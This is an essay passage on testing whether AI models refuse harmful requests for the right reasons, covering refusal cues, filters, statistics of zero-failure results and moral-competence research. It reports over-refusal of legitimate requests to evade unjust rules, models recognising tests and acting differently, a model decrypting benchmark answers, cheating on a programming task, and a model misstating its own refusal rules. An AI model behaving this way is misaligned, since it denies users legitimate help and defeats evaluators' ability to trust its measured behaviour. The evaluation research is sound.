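Testers can also add cues to harmless requests. For example, they could ask how to get into the habit of emailing a neighbor. If one of the phrases in that request is enough to trigger a refusal, the assistant will refuse it too. When several cues are each enough, removing them one at a time may show no effect because the remaining cues still trigger a refusal. Adding each cue to a request that lacks the others avoids this problem, but it misses rules that require two cues together.

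### Topics, filters and familiar variants

Once testers have excluded the cues they suspect, they know that the refusals depended on something else the variants shared, which may be harm. A model that refuses everything would also pass, but testers could identify it with a few ordinary harmless requests.

A model that reacts to a topic is harder to detect, since it may answer most harmless requests only because they are about something else. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested for this with one broad topic, breaking rules. They used a language model to generate 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help evading a rule. In the control cases, the rule is fair and a model should decline. In the others, the rule is unjust, comes from a body with no authority to make it, applies unfairly or deserves an exception. One such rule is a housing policy that discriminates based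 on family status.

Across 18 model configurations, the models gave usable help with 24.6% of requests to evade defective rules and 4.2% of requests to evade fair ones, so they were somewhat sensitive to whether a rule deserved to be followed. A test made up only of reworded requests to evade fair rules would have given them a score of about 96%, without showing that they also declined about three-quarters of requests to evade defective rules. Potentially dangerous knowledge explains only some of those refusals. When Pattison and colleagues set aside the cases that needed such knowledge, the models still declined 59.6% of requests to evade defective rules.

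The GPT-5.4 models helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests to evade defective rules, so none of them can have had a gap of more than about 11 percentage points between defective and fair rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the control cases. Pattison and colleagues describe it as more permissive rather than more discriminating, but its gap of 24.5 points was slightly larger than the average of 20.3.

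Whether these refusals are errors depends on the rules the model is supposed to follow. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, suspects that OpenAI's Model Spec caused the low rates of help. If so, the GPT-5.4 models may have been following their developer's policy, and the criticism applies to the policy. Either way, the refusals did not depend much on whether the rule was good.

An outside filter can also produce a pass. If a product runs a guard model alongside the chat model, people who test the product see only the combined result. The product may well be safe, but they can learn little from its refusals about the chat model's reasons. Developers can check by sending the same prompts with the filter switched off. If the chat model then helps, the filter was responsible for the pass. This matters when other people run the chat model without the filter, as they can with any model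 they can download.

Finally, a model may pass because it trained on the same kinds of variant that appear in the test. BERT's extra training on language inference, for example, did not carry over to every type of sentence. BCT may carry a similar risk, because it seems able to make answers more alike without making activations more alike. To check, a developer can keep one kind of variant out of training and use it only in the test. Outside testers rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so they need to invent kinds of variant that nobody has published.

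### Tests that models recognize

The prompts in a benchmark may all look like test prompts, however much their wording varies. A model that refuses more carefully when it recognizes a test could pass and then behave differently in ordinary use.

There is now good evidence that models can tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. In every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. As with harmfulness, this shows only that the activations contain the information. In a few cases, models have clearly acted on such information. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

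The ability to recognize tests has also spread quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that recognition takes several forms. A developer who rules out one form may therefore still have a model that recognizes tests in another way.

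For refusal tests, the most important question is whether recognizing the test changes a model's decisions. Anthropic's audits of its own models partly answer this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model, using evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2's activations, concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much these choices changed, or in which direction.

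Recognizing a test can make a model look better or worse, and the direction matters because only looking better would produce a false pass. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognize tests, notes that a model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it takes the scenario for a simulation with no real consequences.

Two recent experiments checked whether a model behaves the same when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate (57% to 53%). peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from one deliberately artificial task.

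By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. They studied how the models responded to warnings and restrictions when working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the test was for changed them a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

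If a model's behavior depends on what it infers about a test's purpose, refusal benchmarks may be especially vulnerable, because a list of blunt requests for harmful instructions makes it clear that the tester is looking for refusals. Testers could check whether this affects a passing result by placing the same requests in a setting that closely resembles ordinary use, such as late in a long conversation about something else. A much lower refusal rate there would suggest that the model had been reacting to the test, provided that it still refused in a control version where the same long conversation was clearly part of a test. Without that control, the length of the conversation could explain the drop.

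### No failures in 370 requests

A perfect score also leaves room for failures that the test happened to miss. Suppose a model responds safely to 370 harmful seeds, the number in Zhou and colleagues' study, and treat the seeds as independent draws from some larger group of requests. If the model fails on a share *p* of that group, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁷⁰. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

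*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/370) ≈ 0.8%.

A two-sided interval uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 1.0%. The one-sided limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of seeds.

A failure rate of 0.8% would still mean 8,000 unsafe answers per million such requests. To lower the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent seeds without a failure. The limit also covers only failures the grader detects. If the grader misses a fifth of all failures, the limit for 370 seeds rises from 0.8% to about 1.0%.

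The formula assumes that results are independent, but forms of the same request tend to fail together. Writing four variants of each seed brings the total to 1,850 prompts, and putting that number into the formula would give a limit of 0.16%, which is far too low. In the extreme case, where a request that is safe in one form is safe in all five, the other four forms add no information about the failure rate.

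Statisticians often adjust for this with an effective sample size. For *n* seeds with *m* forms each, it is approximately

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between results for two forms of the same seed. With *ρ* = 0, the 1,850 prompts count in full. With *ρ* = 0.5, they are worth about 617 independent prompts, for a limit of roughly 0.5%. With *ρ* = 1, they are worth 370.

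If a model never fails a test, there is no data on how its failures cluster, so testers can't estimate *ρ* from the test. In the studies that did record failures, they clustered by request, as in Zhou and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the cautious choice is to count seeds. Testing the extra forms is still worthwhile, because the 0.8% then applies to requests that fail in at least one of the five forms, not just in their original wording.

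Passing on these five forms would not show that a model would pass on a sixth. Even if the five were a random sample of all the ways to reword a request, five passes would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). The sample is also not random, because testers choose forms they have thought of and know how to produce. In the past-tense study, for example, GPT-4o responded safely to nearly all the direct requests, but not to the past-tense versions.

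The seeds come from two public benchmarks, not from a random sample of real requests. A limit calculated from them applies only to similar requests, and people with harmful aims may ask for other things.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In research on moral judgment, too, a model can score well without answering for good reasons. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers based on the considerations that make them appropriate.

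Joshua May and his co-authors call the main obstacle to showing competence the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without real understanding. Its training data include the standard moral dilemmas and much commentary on them, so a sensible answer to a famous dilemma could repeat what others have written. May told UAB Reporter (2026) that talk of AI "moral expertise" assumes a capacity that researchers have no tests for.

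The paper proposes several kinds of test. One uses new cases designed so that a familiar response would be wrong, such as a sperm donation within a family, which a model might condemn for reasons that apply only to ordinary cases of incest. Another repeats the same case in different wordings and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and short-answer versions of a question. A third changes details within a case, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

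Changing the day is an invariance test, and adding the party is a directional one. Unlike either test alone, the new cases separate the relevant consideration from the features that usually accompany it, much as McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs separated inference from word overlap.

For refusals, competence means that the model's decision depends on what makes the request harmful. This is narrower than understanding, and tests can investigate it without settling whether a language model understands anything. Haas and colleagues also mention that people in different cultures disagree about what is morally relevant, a difficulty that better tests won't remove. A developer's written policy settles many of these disagreements about refusals, at least for testing.

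Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for these tests. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harm and compared the rules with their behavior. Llama 3.3 70B stated that it always refuses in 36 categories, but its behavior matched those rules 21% of the time on average. o4-mini's behavior matched its rules most often, at 80% overall, though it stated no testable rule for 13 categories.

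These scores are probably too low. Mittal's program counted any substantial answer without a refusal phrase as help, which would include nonsense replies to encoded prompts. But Llama refused only 56% of the harmful requests even in their original wording, so its statement that it always refuses was clearly false.

A model's answer can also discuss the right consideration and still go against it. In more than half of the refusals that Pattison and colleagues recorded for defective rules, the judge model marked the answer as discussing whether the rule deserved to be followed. Human reviewers thought the judge did this too often, so the true share is probably lower. Still, thoughtful discussion of an unjust rule is not good evidence that the injustice much affected the decision.

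### When the relevant facts do not stand out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the great majority tested moral judgment with scenarios that point to the facts that matter, which makes the task easier. A model might do well on these scenarios by reacting to moral vocabulary.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested what happens without that help. The study began with 12 scenarios from earlier research. Six models and a group of people with no philosophical training listed the morally relevant facts in each scenario, weighed them, explained why they mattered and reached a conclusion. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. Four models did significantly better than the untrained group at identifying the relevant facts, and none did worse.

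In a second experiment, the researchers removed the morally loaded language from 12 unpublished scenarios and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant details. None of the models now did better than people at identifying the relevant facts, and three did significantly worse. The published estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of winning a comparison with a human answer fell from about 53% to 41%, and DeepSeek V3's from about 54% to 47%. The models were still about as good as people at explaining why facts mattered and at reaching a conclusion, so their difficulty seems to have been noticing the facts and judging their importance.

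The two experiments also used different scenarios, human answers and assessors, so the missing vocabulary may not explain the whole change. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer, which gave the humans an advantage. The sample of 12 scenarios is also small. The results suggest that success on cases with clear moral signals does not carry over to cases without them.

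A larger study by the same group was more favorable to the models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 scenarios with and without distractions (unrelated stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories). A program measured how similar each model's lists of relevant facts were in the two conditions. Average similarity for each model was between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A very small model did much worse, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

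This does not quite overturn the earlier result, because the two studies tested different things. When choosing the 1,000 scenarios, the researchers favored those with the strongest moral vocabulary, whereas the earlier study had deliberately removed such vocabulary. Current models seem to be good at keeping track of prominent moral facts despite added noise, but how well they notice less prominent ones remains unclear.

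Similarity to the original list is also a fairly weak standard, because a list that left out one crucial fact could still be much closer to the original than to a list about another subject. The researchers call invariance "necessary but not sufficient", since a model that gave the same generic list every time would be perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated scenarios is in effect a simple directional test, and it partly guards against this problem because such a model would give the generic list for those scenarios too. Lazar, who worked on both studies, thinks models may have more or less mastered this task for written scenarios, but accepts that the test may not be sensitive enough to show their remaining weaknesses.

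### Whether the reason matters

One could reply that none of this matters to users. Someone whose email account is at risk wants the model to refuse, and has no obvious reason to care whether it refuses because of the harm, the topic or a filter. If a model has responded safely to a large, representative sample of requests, that is good evidence that it will respond safely to similar ones.

This reply is largely right for requests like those in the sample. If the failure rate is well measured, knowing why the model behaves as it does would add little. Rejecting an effective filter for lacking moral competence would also be a mistake.

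The reply is much weaker for cases that nobody has tested. The two assistants described earlier both refuse every reworded request to get into a neighbor's account, one because the request mentions getting into an account and the other because the user has no right to the account. If a user asks how to have a neighbor's incoming messages forwarded to them, without mentioning getting into the account, the first assistant may help and the second will refuse. Someone who knows what each assistant's decisions depend on can predict this difference without testing.

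Haas and colleagues make a similar argument for competence, which they think is probably the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale. Their example of a high-stakes use is deciding who receives an organ transplant, where no test could cover every combination of facts that would come up.

Evidence about a model's reasons also comes from a limited number of tests, so it too may not generalize to new cases. A model could base its decisions on harm in every tested case and on something else in the next one. But when a model's decisions have followed one relevant feature through many unrelated changes, a prediction based on that feature is better supported than one based on a list of past refusals.

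Lazar makes a related distinction between robustness, his word for invariance, and coherence. A model is coherent if its answers to relevantly different cases make sense together. To test this, his group wrote sets of seven statements that became steadily better or worse, for example by increasing an amount, and had models choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. A coherent model should choose the better statements more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model without assistant training. Coherence seemed to be lower for subjects further from the models' safety training, where predictions are most needed, but Lazar presents this as a hypothesis his group has yet to test.

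### The smallest useful set of tests

To support a claim about the model's reasons, testers need at least two prompts for each seed, one harmful and one harmless, that differ only in the detail that makes one harmful. Both prompts should use a kind of wording that is unlikely to be in the model's training data, avoid every phrase the testers suspect of triggering refusals, and appear in a setting that resembles ordinary use. The testers should also turn off any filter outside the model. For example, a user who has been asking about computer problems for a while might ask how to read a next-door neighbor's messages while the neighbor is away. In the harmless version, the user asks how to read their own messages while traveling.

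The table shows what each explanation of a model's earlier refusals predicts for such a pair.

| What the refusals depended on | Harmful version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the request harmful | refuses | helps |
| Nothing: the model refuses everything | refuses | refuses |
| The topic | refuses | refuses |
| The suspected phrases | helps | helps |
| An outside filter | helps | helps |
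| Kinds of variant seen in training | helps | helps |
| Signs of a test | helps | helps |

Only a model that responds to the harm gets both prompts right. If a model gets one wrong, the pair alone won't show why, because several causes could produce the same mistake. Testers would then restore, one at a time, the familiar wording, the suspected phrases, the filter and the signs of a test to see which brings the refusal back.

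A model could get one pair right by chance, so testers should repeat each prompt and use several hundred seeds from different areas of harm. The model needs to refuse the harmful versions much more often than the harmless ones, but it doesn't need a perfect score.

The main remaining risk is a cue that all the harmful versions share and nobody suspected. In the email pair, the harmful version mentions another person and the harmless one doesn't, so a model could get both right by refusing whenever a request involves someone else's messages or accounts. Some harmless versions should therefore involve other people too. For example, a user might want to set up a new email account for a grandparent.
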